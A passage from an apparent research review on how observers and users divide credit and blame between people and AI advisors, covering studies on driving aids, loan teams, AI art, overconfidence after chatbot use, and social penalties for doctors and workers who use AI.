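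A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices and divided the responsibility for each between the decision-maker and the source of the advice. On their scale, 0 meant that the decision-maker was fully responsible, 50 meant that the two were equally responsible, and 100 meant that the source of the advice was fully responsible. A higher number therefore means more responsibility for the source. These are the averages when the decision-maker did what the advice recommended:

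| Choice | Advice from a person | Advice from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 37.50 | 34.95 |
| Selfish | 37.79 | 35.74 |

After a generous choice, judges assigned a human advisor 2.55 points more responsibility than an AI advisor. The gap is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but very small compared with how much individual judges differed from each other (the standard deviation was about 25 points). The decision-maker kept nearly two thirds of the responsibility whether the advice came from a human or an AI.

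Whether the choice was generous or selfish mattered even less. The AI's share was less than one point lower for a generous choice, so there is no sign here that AI gets more credit than blame. Whether the decision-maker had followed the advice did matter. When someone chose generously against a human advisor's selfish advice, the advisor's share was 17.99, compared with 37.50 when the advisor had recommended the generous choice.

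We would expect this pattern if observers were responding to the AI's contribution. Advice to be selfish makes a selfish choice more likely, just as advice to be generous makes a generous one more likely, so the AI contributes to both in the same way. The AI in Alex's car, by contrast, made the escape more likely and the crash less likely. That difference could explain why the asymmetry is so large in one study and absent in the other.

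The comparison has weaknesses. A generous choice is a good act, which isn't the same as advice that turns out well. Leib and colleagues treated the division of responsibility as an exploratory measure and had not planned a specific test of it. Because the judges divided a fixed total, the split would have been the same even if they had given both parties twice as much credit as blame. The judges also never read the advice, and learning that the AI produces text by predicting the next word may have made it seem less like an advisor to them.

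Leib and colleagues also had a behavioural measure, but only of disapproval. Judges could spend up to 20 points of their own money to take points away from a decision-maker. After a selfish choice that followed selfish advice, they spent an average of 4.35 points if the advice came from a person and 4.33 if it came from an AI. Judges could not pay to reward anyone, so the experiment can't show whether the source of the advice affects how much people would spend to reward a good choice.

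In *The blame game*, a master's thesis on investment advice, Schneider (2023) also found no significant effect of outcome. Schneider asked 586 people to imagine joining an investment programme in which an experienced portfolio manager and an AI choose the portfolio together. In the scenario, the portfolio did either better or worse than the market over the next year. Participants rated the manager and the AI on separate nine-point scales. The manager averaged 6.83 and the AI 6.59, and neither the overall level of the ratings nor the gap between them changed significantly with the outcome. Here too, the AI's role in choosing the portfolio was the same in both versions.

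This result is weak evidence. A fifth of the participants answered incorrectly when asked how the portfolio had done, and 42 per cent misidentified the type of AI. People who didn't know the outcome can't have responded to it, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Participants who trusted the AI more also rated both the AI and the manager higher, perhaps because some of them chose high numbers for everything.

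### Hindsight and looser standards

Contribution can explain most of these results, but a bias could also affect them. Longin and colleagues suggested that something like the "other-serving bias" might apply to AI. The term comes from *Other-serving bias in advice-taking* (Palmeira, Spassova and Keh, 2015), which reports five studies of how people judge an advisor and themselves after making a decision. Decision-makers showed the reverse of the self-serving bias, holding the advisor more responsible and themselves less responsible after a good outcome than after a bad one.

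Palmeira and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. When people learn that a decision turned out well, as the advisor had led them to expect, they start to see the result as having been under the advisor's control, so the advisor seems more responsible for it. A bad outcome doesn't match that expectation, so it doesn't have this effect. For example, a patient might see an unusual diagnosis as a gamble at the appointment but, after recovering, feel that the doctor had known all along.

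The driving results fit only part of this pattern. As the bias predicts, the AI got more responsibility for the good outcome. The bias also predicts that the driver, Alex, would get less responsibility for avoiding a crash than for having one, but Alex got 3 points more. A comparison with unaided driving does show a trace of the expected effect. Without a working assistant, the difference was 18 points, so the AI's help removed most of Alex's advantage. The studies also had different judges, since Palmeira and colleagues studied people judging their own decisions, whereas outsiders judged Alex.

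Hindsight bias is also hard to tell from a reasonable inference. A patient's recovery is some evidence that the advice was good, and an observer should take it into account. In the example of the 100 patients, the advice made the difference in a quarter of the recoveries. An observer who knew the recovery rates with and without the advice, and still thought it had made the difference in half of them, would be giving it too much credit. The driving stories include no such rates. Nobody can say how often Alex would have braked in time without a warning, so there is no correct rating to compare with the participants' answers.

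Another explanation concerns who people are willing to treat as an agent. Longin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Stuart and Kneer, who found that people blamed an AI less when the outcome was harmful than when it was neutral. Stuart and Kneer suggested that after harm, people want to identify who is responsible and apply a strict standard for who can have intentions and act on them, which a human meets more easily than an AI. When no harm occurs, they suggested, people apply the standard more loosely and are more willing to treat the human and the AI alike.

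This matches the driving results rather well, since the AI was 68 points below the driver after a crash and about level after an escape. But Stuart and Kneer's finding was about blame for neutral and harmful outcomes, and credit for a success may work differently. Their explanation also does not fit the other experiments well. Theft from bank accounts is a serious harm, yet Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI for it more than the user. Leib and colleagues' judges held the AI no less responsible for a selfish choice than for a generous one.

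The three explanations are compatible, but they make different predictions about bad advice. Suppose Alex's assistant wrongly reports a clear road, Alex drives on, and the cars collide. If participants respond only to contribution, the AI should get about as much blame for the crash as it got credit for the escape. If they apply a stricter standard of agency after harm, it should get less blame than credit. The hindsight account predicts the same, because a crash is not what the assistant led Alex to expect. The existing stories can't distinguish between these explanations because the AI never makes a mistake in them.

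### Calling the AI a tool or an agent

In 2018, the auction house Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. Christie's said an artificial intelligence had created it. The money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected, printed and marketed the image. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old who had published very similar code online, got nothing, and neither did the researchers who invented the underlying method.

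Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, used this case to study how descriptions of an AI affect the credit people give. In one experiment, participants read about an artwork made with AI. Some read about an artist using the AI as a tool, and others about a humanlike AI artist that acted on its own. The story ended either in success, with the work selling at a prestigious auction house, or in failure, with a fine for breaking copyright law.

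Participants who read about an AI artist assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. The pattern was similar when they divided the award or fine among the humans. With either description, however, the artist got the largest share of any human, ahead of the curator, the technologist and the people whose work had trained the system.

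These shifts did not depend significantly on whether the work had led to a sale or a fine. Changing the description therefore seems to move credit and blame in the same direction, so it can't by itself explain why an AI would get more of one than the other. In the driving stories, the assistant is "expert-level" and "tells the driver what to do" whether or not Alex crashes. This language might help explain why some responsibility shifted from the driver to the AI but not to the fog lights, but it can't explain a difference between the crash and no-crash stories because it appears in both.

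An earlier experiment in the same paper does hint at a difference between credit and blame. Epstein and colleagues measured how humanlike each participant thought the AI was, without varying how they described it. People who saw it as more humanlike held it more responsible, and this link was stronger for the fine (r = 0.50) than for the sale (r = 0.21, not quite significant). So people may need to see something like a mind in a machine to blame it, but not to credit it. This gives some support to Stuart and Kneer's idea of a looser standard when nothing has gone wrong, although Epstein and colleagues looked for this difference only after seeing the data.

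Suppose one clinic advertises a recovery with the line "Our AI found the disease", and another describes the same events as "Our doctor used AI to find the disease". If the results of the art experiments carry over to advice, the public will give the first clinic's doctor less credit and will instead credit the company that built the software with some of the success.

They also show how much the ratings depend on which parties an experiment includes. Longin and colleagues asked participants to rate only Alex and the assistant. Some participants who gave the assistant a high rating may have been thinking of its engineers, whom they could not rate separately. Carro and Lagnado found that adding the developer to the hacking story lowered participants' ratings of the user as a cause, but not their ratings of the AI. The hacking story involved harm, and none of these studies tested the effect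 of adding the developer to a story about an escape or a recovery.

### Help from an AI and help from a colleague

The driving study compares a person who has an AI's help with a person who has none. But many people who consult an AI could have consulted a colleague instead, and comparing AI help with a colleague's help can give a very different impression. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that made this comparison, all about failures, with 1,801 people in total.

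In each experiment, participants read about a bank employee who works with either an AI system or another employee to process loan applications. An investigation then finds that the team has made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. Participants never learned which of the two was at fault. They divided responsibility between them on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more for the employee.

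Participants gave the employee about 10 more points of responsibility when the partner was an AI than when it was a human. In a case of discriminatory lending, for example, observers gave the employee 64 points with an AI partner and 55 with a human one. The gap ranged from 7 to 14 points across the experiments. It also appeared when participants imagined themselves as the employee, although they then took less responsibility overall. The gap was no larger for serious harm than for a trivial filing error that made another team work some overtime.

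Nyilasy and colleagues think the human partner seems more responsible for what the team does because of autonomy. They suggest people assume that an AI at work operates within limits set by others, while its human partner is free to question it, overrule it or ask for help. In the second experiment, participants also divided autonomy between the two partners, giving the employee a score of about 71 with an AI partner and 53 with a human one. This difference could statistically account for 5.3 of the 12.2 points of extra responsibility.

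Two other explanations had less support. Participants thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, meaning that it was less able to plan, remember, understand feelings and tell right from wrong, but their ratings of its mind didn't predict how they divided responsibility. Working with an AI also didn't make participants feel that their own worth was under threat, a feeling that might have led them to take responsibility for mistakes to prove their value.

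The evidence for autonomy is suggestive but not conclusive. Nyilasy and colleagues measured perceived autonomy without changing it, so they can't be sure that it caused the judgements of responsibility. Participants also answered both questions by dividing a scale between the same two partners, so someone who favoured the employee on one might have done the same on the other out of habit.

Carro and Lagnado provide a better test because they varied what the AI was free to decide. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI (82 versus 62). When the user asked only for money and the AI chose the hacking, they rated the AI at 80 and the user at 51. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant further difference. This suggests people do care who had the freedom to choose, but they seem to assume an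 AI has little of it unless they are told otherwise.

The same effect might appear after a success, since an employee who could have overruled the AI can also be credited with the judgement to leave a good recommendation alone. By this reasoning, a doctor should get more credit for a correct diagnosis reached with an AI than for one reached with a colleague. The closest test comes from the generous choices in Leib and colleagues' study. With their scale reversed, decision-makers got 65.05 points of responsibility for following an AI's generous advice and 62.50 for following a person's. This difference is in the predicted direction, but it is about a quarter of the size that Nyilasy and colleagues found.

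The smaller effect probably comes from the design of the experiment rather than from the results being good, since Leib and colleagues found a gap of only 2.05 points for selfish choices. Their judges knew that one person had made the choice and that the AI or human advisor had only written a recommendation. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants didn't know who had done what, so they had much more room to make assumptions about what an AI is allowed to do.

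There are still reasons to expect a smaller effect for successes. After a mistake, people want to know whose job it was to prevent it, so they focus on the employee, who can be disciplined or dismissed. They have less need to find such a person after a success. The art experiments also suggest a smaller effect. If seeing an AI as humanlike has more to do with blame than with credit, then the AI's apparent lack of autonomy should reduce its blame more than its credit.

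The driving study and the loan experiments can both be right because they make different comparisons. In one, the human gets less responsibility with an AI's help than with no help, while in the other, the human gets more responsibility with an AI than with a human colleague. Together with the small difference for generous choices, these findings suggest how an observer might judge three doctors who reach the same correct diagnosis. The doctor who worked alone would get the most credit, and the doctor who consulted an AI would get less, but perhaps slightly more than the doctor who asked a colleague.

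## Do people who succeed with AI's help credit themselves?

The doctor has more at stake than any observer. After the patient recovers, the doctor might publicly claim credit by telling colleagues "I caught it", privately believe that their own judgement made the difference, or believe that they could find such a disease without the AI next time. A doctor may do one of these without the others. For example, a doctor who says "I caught it" may know that the AI ranked the disease first, and one who publicly thanks the software may still be too sure of finding the next case alone.

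Self-serving bias would lead people to take the credit when an AI's advice works and blame the AI when it doesn't. The usual explanation is that this protects self-esteem. *Do We Blame it on the Machine?* (Jia, Wu and Sundar, 2022) cites earlier work suggesting that the bias is strongest when other people are watching, when the person was free to choose, and when they care a lot about doing well. All three conditions apply to most doctors. The bias can also arise without vanity, because people usually plan to succeed and so see a success as their plan working and a failure as something getting in the way.

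The bias sometimes appears when people deal with machines. In *Don't Blame the Computer* (2003), the marketing scholar Youngme Moon found that consumers tended to take credit for good outcomes and blame the computer for bad ones, though less so if they had told it personal things. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), a study of people working with an automated aid, suggests a subtler form, in which people protect their self-esteem by undervaluing correct recommendations. This is only a hypothesis, proposed afterwards to explain a non-significant result.

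Advice studies sometimes find the reverse, an other-serving bias in which decision-makers hold the advisor more responsible for a good outcome than for a bad one. One possible reason is that people who follow good advice can credit the advisor and still feel clever for having listened. Sharing credit after a success is also much easier than accepting blame after a failure, so people have less reason to resist it.

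People may also be modest about their own role whatever the result. In *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), participants considered three scenarios with automated systems and held another person more responsible than themselves in each. Nyilasy and colleagues found the same for mistakes in loan processing. Holding others more responsible looks self-serving after a mistake, but if people also do it after a success, they are giving away credit.

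### Who earned the win?

Brailsford and colleagues examined these possibilities by comparing actors and observers after good and bad outcomes. They used Bayesian modelling, which estimates how probable different effects are given the data, and analysed themes in participants' responses. Overall, participants tended to attribute more responsibility to the AI.

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) report that participants were more likely to hold the person and the AI jointly responsible after a good outcome. After a bad one, participants tended to hold only one of them responsible, but which one varied.

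Neither half of this pattern looks self-serving, because a self-serving person would take sole credit for the success and reliably blame the AI for the failure. But the pattern combines actors and observers, so the actors could still have a modest self-serving tendency.

Sharing credit for a success but not blame for a failure can also be accurate. In the imaginary case, the correct diagnosis needed both the AI's ranking and a doctor willing to reconsider, but a single bad mistake might have been enough to cause a wrong one.

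Parakh and Feigh's own experiment suggests that people also think harder about failures. Their 26 participants commanded five aircraft in a naval battle game, with one AI advising on attack and another on defence. Players saw the final score only after a series of decisions. They changed their strategy more after bad games than after good ones, and tended to attribute a bad result to one of the two AIs, often without identifying the decisions that had caused it. Players have less reason to work out who deserves credit for a good result, so mistaken beliefs about credit may last longer.

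Jia and colleagues studied people who had actually worked with a machine. They asked 31 students to find three hidden treasures as fast as possible with help from a phone app, which they introduced as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards, the researchers told each student that their rank was either first or 68th out of 74 players. They had assigned these rankings in advance, so a difference between winners and losers should reflect the announced result and not real skill.

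The students then rated how far they agreed that they had "control over the game process" and that the app had "deliberately acted in the given way". Winners felt somewhat more in control than losers, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Winners and losers did not differ significantly in how deliberate they found the app (p = 0.15).

The clearest effect depended on personality. Less sociable students felt more in control after winning than after losing, as self-serving bias predicts. But they also tended to see the app as acting more deliberately when they won (p = 0.058), so they didn't take credit away from it. Among more sociable students, winning had a smaller or opposite effect.

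These results are tentative because there were only 31 participants. The questions also don't quite measure credit. A student can feel in control of a treasure hunt and still think the app's directions won it, and a program can act "deliberately" without contributing anything useful. Feeling more in control after coming first may be reasonable, since winning is some evidence of having chosen well.

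The study also provides limited evidence about public claims. Less sociable students were more eager to talk to friends about the game if they had won, although this result also fell just short of significance (p = 0.058), and talking about a win isn't the same as claiming credit for it. Jia and colleagues mention the older idea of "basking in reflected glory", in which people advertise their connection to a winner, as when a football fan says "we won". A doctor might similarly boost their own reputation by telling everyone about the hospital's brilliant new AI, without claiming to have made the diagnosis.

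### Learning about oneself from a shared result

Economists can study self-serving bias more precisely by asking people to put numbers on their beliefs. Suppose Maya and her partner have each taken a quiz, and Maya thinks each of them has a 50 per cent chance of having scored in the top half. She then gets a report on the team. The report is good 90 per cent of the time if both scored in the top half, 50 per cent if only one did, and 10 per cent if neither did.

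Maya should raise her estimate for herself from 50 to 70 per cent after a good report and lower it to 30 after a bad one. The same numbers apply to her partner, because the report doesn't distinguish between them. One good report and one bad one should cancel out and leave her at 50. If she ends up at 60, she has given the good news too much weight.

Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2024), in *What to Blame?*, tested how people learn from shared results. According to King's College London's *How we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024), 426 students first took a computerised quiz. Each then had as a partner either a person who had taken the same quiz or a "virtual robot". The students received feedback on the team's performance and assessed both their own performance and their partner's. They could then swap to a new, randomly selected partner before making the assessments again.

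Students with a human partner gave good feedback more weight than bad feedback, which made them more confident in themselves. Surprisingly, they also judged their partners too favorably. This made them reluctant to switch partners, even when a new one might have been better.

A self-serving person doesn't have to run the partner down. In Coutts and colleagues' model, not knowing the partner's ability gives people more freedom to deceive themselves about their own. Maya can fit almost any team result to a flattering view of her ability by adjusting what she believes about her partner. Thinking well of the partner can also be convenient. Coutts suggests that people who want to see themselves as the key player could take on all the work, but would then risk finding out that they aren't as good as they thought.

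An early version of the work, described in Tinbergen Institute's *CREED Seminars Amsterdam*, included outsiders who judged a two-person team they didn't belong to. The outsiders responded evenly to good and bad feedback and didn't favour either member. So the bias probably comes from having a stake in the result, not just from the difficulty of the calculation.

When the partner was a machine, the bias disappeared. Students gave good and bad feedback similar weight and formed more accurate beliefs about their own performance. In a further experiment, people distorted their beliefs more when outcomes came from human actions. Murad concluded that overconfidence seems to be less of a problem for employees who work with "a robot or an AI tool".

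This is encouraging, but the robot wasn't much like an AI advisor. It was a random number that took the teammate's place in the feedback. It gave no advice and had no part in the quiz, so the students knew that all their answers were their own. A doctor who rechecks blood results after reading an AI's ranking can't separate their own contribution from the AI's so easily. An AI that explains its reasoning in fluent prose may also seem more like a colleague than a random number does, so the bias could return.

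People who credit a machine for good feedback may still think better of themselves because of it. *When success doesn't stick* describes an experiment in which participants judged, trial by trial, whether feedback reflected their own performance or the intervention of an artificial agent. Feedback they attributed to the agent still changed their expectations of their own performance, but only about half as much as feedback they attributed to themselves. The agent interfered with the feedback and didn't help with the task, so a doctor who attributes a diagnosis to an AI may react differently. Still, the doctor might sincerely say that the AI found the disease and come away feeling like a better diagnostician.

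### Mistaking the tool's competence for one's own

Psychologists raised this possibility before language models were widely available. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil asked some people to look up explanations online, for example of how a zip works. Those people then rated themselves as better able to explain unrelated things, as if they had mistaken access to the internet for their own knowledge. In *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (2021), Ward found that people who had answered general knowledge questions with Google expected to know more in future without the internet. Ward suggested that search is so fast and easy that people don't notice where their own knowledge ends.

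Language models might make this worse, since people can hand them much more of the thinking. The best-known evidence is *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). In the first study, 246 people used ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and had to send it at least one message per question. The second study had 452 participants, some with ChatGPT and some without, and promised them a bonus for accurately estimating their own scores.

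| | Average score (out of 20) | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Study 2, with AI | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

People with AI overestimated their scores by nearly 4 points, but so did people without it. In the first study, bias estimated with a statistical model was greater among people with AI than among 3,543 people who had earlier answered the same questions unaided. But in the second study, where both groups had the same incentive, the simple difference between estimated and actual scores was no bigger with AI.

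The question also asked how many problems participants had solved "using the AI". An inflated answer could come from overrating oneself, overrating the AI, or both. Fernandes and colleagues collected other estimates that help to separate these. In the first study, participants guessed how many problems they would solve without AI, once before the task and once after it:

- Before using the AI, the average guess was 11.64.
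- After using the AI, it was 11.61.

The earlier unaided sample scored 9.45 on average, so these guesses were probably about 2 points too high. But people guessed just as high before using the chatbot, so its help on twenty problems did not raise their average estimate of what they could do alone.

Participants did raise their opinion of the AI. Before the task, they guessed that it would get 16.54 problems right on its own, and afterwards they guessed 17.74. Its real average was 13.65. They estimated that using the AI had added 4.9 points to their score (16.50 − 11.61), but the real gain, compared with the earlier sample, was about 3.5. On average, these participants gave the AI too much credit for their success, and more than half of them said they had relied on it heavily. A smaller group of 31 described it as a partner, with phrases such as "we did this". They gave themselves and the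 AI the highest joint estimate, 18.2, but scored only 13.1.

These figures combine right and wrong answers, so they can't show how people assign credit for a particular success. They also come from a 2024 model. A current model would probably answer nearly all of these questions correctly, so an estimate of 17 might be too low.

Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, interprets the same experiments differently, proposing that AI improves what people produce much faster than what they understand, and that people judge their own ability by what they produce. If so, using the AI should have raised people's guesses about their unaided performance, but it didn't. Koch's account might still hold for work such as writing a report, which, unlike answering multiple-choice questions, can leave people with something impressive that has their name on it. Ward's explanation depends on help that goes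 unnoticed, but people who have to consult a chatbot on every question can hardly forget that it helped.

Other evidence supports Koch's view. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and the effect continued after the AI was removed. A doctor who has spent a month with an AI that presents every diagnosis as near certain might therefore become more confident in their own unaided diagnoses, without claiming credit for the AI's diagnoses.

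### Testing people without the AI

A guess about unaided ability is informative only if someone then tests it. In a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, also described by Koch, 994 students practised mathematics over a school term. Students with a standard version of GPT-4 did 48 per cent better during practice than those without it, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam without AI. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), the students didn't recognise this decline.

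Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, found a similar mismatch among 85 people who completed two learning tasks. They compared an ordinary chatbot with three versions meant to encourage reflection, for example by giving hints. People who used the ordinary chatbot felt they understood the material well but learned the least. One reason may be that a fluent answer removes the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check what they know, a mechanism discussed in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026).

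In their own experiment, Maier and colleagues had 704 people practise fraction arithmetic, most of them with an AI assistant that gave full solutions only on request, and then take a test without it. Unlike Fernandes and colleagues' participants, who were too confident, people underestimated their test scores in every condition, including the one without AI, and access to AI had no significant effect on this. The type of task may explain the difference. People often overestimate how well they do on hard problems and underestimate how well they do on easy ones, and most adults probably find fractions easier than law school logic.

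The evidence that AI makes people overestimate their own ability is mixed. People can be badly wrong about how much they have learned, as in the mathematics experiment. But the two studies that asked people to estimate their unaided performance, and had something to compare it with, found no sign that using AI had raised those estimates. Both studies involved a single session, so their results may not hold for someone who uses AI every day for a year and has much more time to forget what working alone was like.

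Long-term users may also lose track of how often they had help. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people used AI for simple tasks more often than people predicted, and that they expected it to save more time and effort than it did. These errors have opposite effects on credit. Doctors who overrate the AI's usefulness will give it too much credit when they remember using it, but if they forget that they used it, they will count the success as unaided.

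Reminding people of what they delegated can help even if they aren't overconfident. Between exercises, Maier and colleagues told some learners how much assistance they had requested and what that meant for their skills. These learners' odds of asking for a complete answer fell by about half, and their odds of succeeding on the unaided test rose by about half. Offering points for working with less help had no detectable effect on either outcome.

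## Does an expert who uses AI look less expert?

Even if a doctor judges their own contribution fairly, patients and colleagues may see it differently. They might think a better doctor wouldn't have needed the help. Psychologists were studying this reaction well before chatbots existed, using simpler diagnostic programs.

In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007) report four experiments in which participants thought a doctor who used no computer aid had the highest diagnostic ability. Students imagined being a patient with a possible ankle fracture or a possible deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg). They read about a consultation with a doctor who used no aid, an unspecified aid, or one developed at a prestigious medical centre, then rated the consultation on five criteria, the most important being the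 doctor's diagnostic ability. The researchers repeated the comparison with 74 patients in a clinic waiting room. In the final experiment, 131 medical students read about a doctor who used no aid, followed an aid's recommendation, or treated the patient more or less aggressively than it recommended.

Surprisingly, the medical students rated a doctor who overruled the computer below one who had never consulted it, even though overruling it clearly shows independent thinking. They may have assumed that a doctor who disagreed with the computer was probably wrong.

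In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013) tested whether people think less of a doctor for using a computer or for needing advice at all. Participants rated a doctor who diagnosed unaided significantly higher than one who used a computer aid, but not significantly higher than one who asked an expert colleague. Attitudes to statistics didn't explain the reaction to the computer. People who believed their health depended mainly on their own actions felt more negative about aided care and more positive about unaided care.

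These experiments were about consultations and provide little evidence about how the doctor's reputation changes once the result is known. Pezzo, Nash and colleagues (2021) varied the result in *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid*. Their participants read about a diagnosis by a doctor or a car mechanic that led to a good or bad outcome. Half were also told that the expert had a computer aid available but hadn't consulted it. After a good outcome, knowing about the unused aid made no significant difference to how competent participants thought either expert was, so the experts got no extra credit for managing without it. After a bad outcome, it still made no difference for the doctor, but participants rated the mechanic as more competent for not having consulted the aid.

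A second experiment included only bad outcomes. Participants gave high ratings to a doctor who followed the aid's advice and low ratings to one who consulted the aid but ignored its advice. Using an aid may therefore make a doctor look less able during the consultation but easier to defend if the treatment fails.

### A line in an advert

Modern studies find a similar penalty for AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults an advert for a family doctor. The advert either didn't mention AI or said that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctor on scales from 1 to 5. In this table, the figures in brackets are Cohen's d, the difference from the advert that didn't mention AI, measured in standard deviations:

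| | AI not mentioned | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 (0.16) | 3.66 (0.22) | 3.58 (0.30) |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 (0.26) | 3.62 (0.30) | 3.61 (0.32) |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 (0.28) | 3.82 (0.22) | 3.72 (0.34) |
| Willingness to book | 3.61 | 3.32 (0.28) | 3.16 (0.40) | 3.15 (0.41) |

All twelve differences are statistically significant but small. Suppose we pick at random one person who saw the advert without AI and one who saw the advert for AI diagnosis. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, the first person would rate competence higher about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the two adverts had the same effect. The first person would also report more willingness to book about 61 per cent of the time.

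When doctors use AI for diagnosis or treatment, patients' willingness to book an appointment falls more than their rating of the doctor's competence, so they may have other reasons to avoid these doctors. Reis and colleagues suggest that people worry about data protection, rising costs and less time with the doctor. These worries could deter patients even from a doctor they consider fully competent.

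The adverts also gave no information about whether the doctor's patients got better, so participants could only predict how good the doctor would be. Their predictions show how expert they thought the doctor was, but not how they would assign credit, because there was no success to give credit for.

Reis, Choi and colleagues used a larger set of measures in a follow-up, *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026). They showed 1,030 people adverts for doctors who either used AI for diagnosis and treatment or never used it. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less competent and less warm. They were less willing to follow those doctors' treatment plans and more likely to want a second opinion. They would also pay less, travel less far and wait fewer days to see them.

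The differences correspond to a Cohen's d of roughly 0.47 for competence and 0.56 for willingness to book. Attitudes didn't necessarily harden between the two studies. A doctor who advertises never using AI may gain approval from people who dislike it, which would widen the gap. Each participant's score also averaged several questions about three doctors, which makes it less noisy than a single rating and so increases d.

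### What colleagues and employers think

Doctors can judge colleagues who use AI more harshly than the public does. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians to rate a doctor who recommended a new drug to a patient with diabetes. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings of the doctor's clinical skill averaged 5.93 without AI and 3.79 when AI was the primary tool, a difference of about one and a half standard deviations. When the doctor used AI only to verify the decision, the average was 4.99.

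The clinicians rated the technology above the midpoint of the scale for ensuring accurate assessments, and rated a version customised for their institution higher still. They seem to have thought that AI improves decisions but that a doctor who relies on it is less skilled. However, the survey went to a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians, and those who chose to take part may have had unusually strong opinions.

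The pattern also appears outside medicine. In one experiment in Reif, Larrick and Soll's *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), participants judged an employee who got help from AI to be lazier, less competent and less diligent than one who got help from another source or none. In another, employees expected this reaction. Both experiments concerned how people worked, not how much credit they deserved for a particular success.

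In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), Acar, Gai and colleagues had 1,026 engineers review identical computer code. Reviewers who believed that the programmer had used AI rated the programmer's competence 9 per cent lower on average. Because the code was identical, it is less likely that people mark down AI users because they expect AI to produce worse work. The drop was larger for women and older workers. Reis and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference of this kind between doctors of different ages, genders or races, so the size of the drop for different groups may depend on the profession.

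Lower opinions can lead to lower pay. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies in which 4,956 participants consistently paid workers less if they had used AI. They did so both in imaginary cases and when deciding the real pay of gig workers. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), some participants gave up part of their own money to reduce the earnings of peers who had used a language model on a task that normally takes effort.

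### Less able, less hardworking or less sure?

Psychologists offer three main explanations for the penalty. One is discounting, since the AI's help makes a success weaker evidence of the doctor's ability. Another is that people infer laziness because AI saves work. A third is that people may see asking for help as a sign of weakness. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, Reif and colleagues expected AI users to face this reaction because people sometimes take help-seeking as a personal failing even when the situation called for it.

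These explanations are hard to separate because they often predict the same ratings, but some of the comparisons help.

The penalty for using AI doesn't seem to come only from asking for help. Shaffer and colleagues found no significant penalty for a doctor who consulted a colleague, though there could have been one too small to detect. Reif and colleagues' work supports the same conclusion. According to the podcast *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, people judge AI users more harshly than workers who get help from a colleague or use other software.

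Discounting also doesn't easily explain this difference. An expert colleague could have made the diagnosis alone, so a colleague's help should make the doctor's ability just as uncertain as a chatbot's help does. Laziness is an easier explanation, because asking a colleague means finding them, describing the case and perhaps looking foolish, whereas asking a chatbot takes a few seconds.

The results for administrative AI are also hard to explain by discounting. Software that books appointments doesn't help with diagnosis, so it gives patients no reason to doubt the doctor's diagnostic skill. Participants still rated a doctor who used AI for administrative work as slightly less competent. They may have inferred that the doctor cuts corners, or transferred their dislike of AI to the person using it.

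But discounting can explain why using AI only to verify a decision helps. When a doctor has already chosen a drug before consulting the AI, observers can see that the doctor reached an answer alone. In Yang and colleagues' study, using AI this way recovered more than half of the lost rating for clinical skill. The remaining loss is harder to explain by discounting. Clinicians may have thought that a doctor who was sure of the answer wouldn't have checked.

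Workers seem to worry about appearing unsure. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. They could then choose whether their public feedback would emphasise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. When the feedback would also reveal how much they had relied on AI, the share who chose confidence more than doubled. This is evidence about workers' fears, which may differ from what employers think.

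The pay studies put more emphasis on effort and on what Kim and colleagues call agency, the extent to which the worker was the source of the main intellectual or creative contribution. Both helped explain the lower pay. Effort is a natural basis for pay, and contestants' effort predicted the bonuses almost perfectly in the box-lifting game described earlier. So an employer may cut an AI user's pay because the work seemed easy, without thinking the worker lacks skill.

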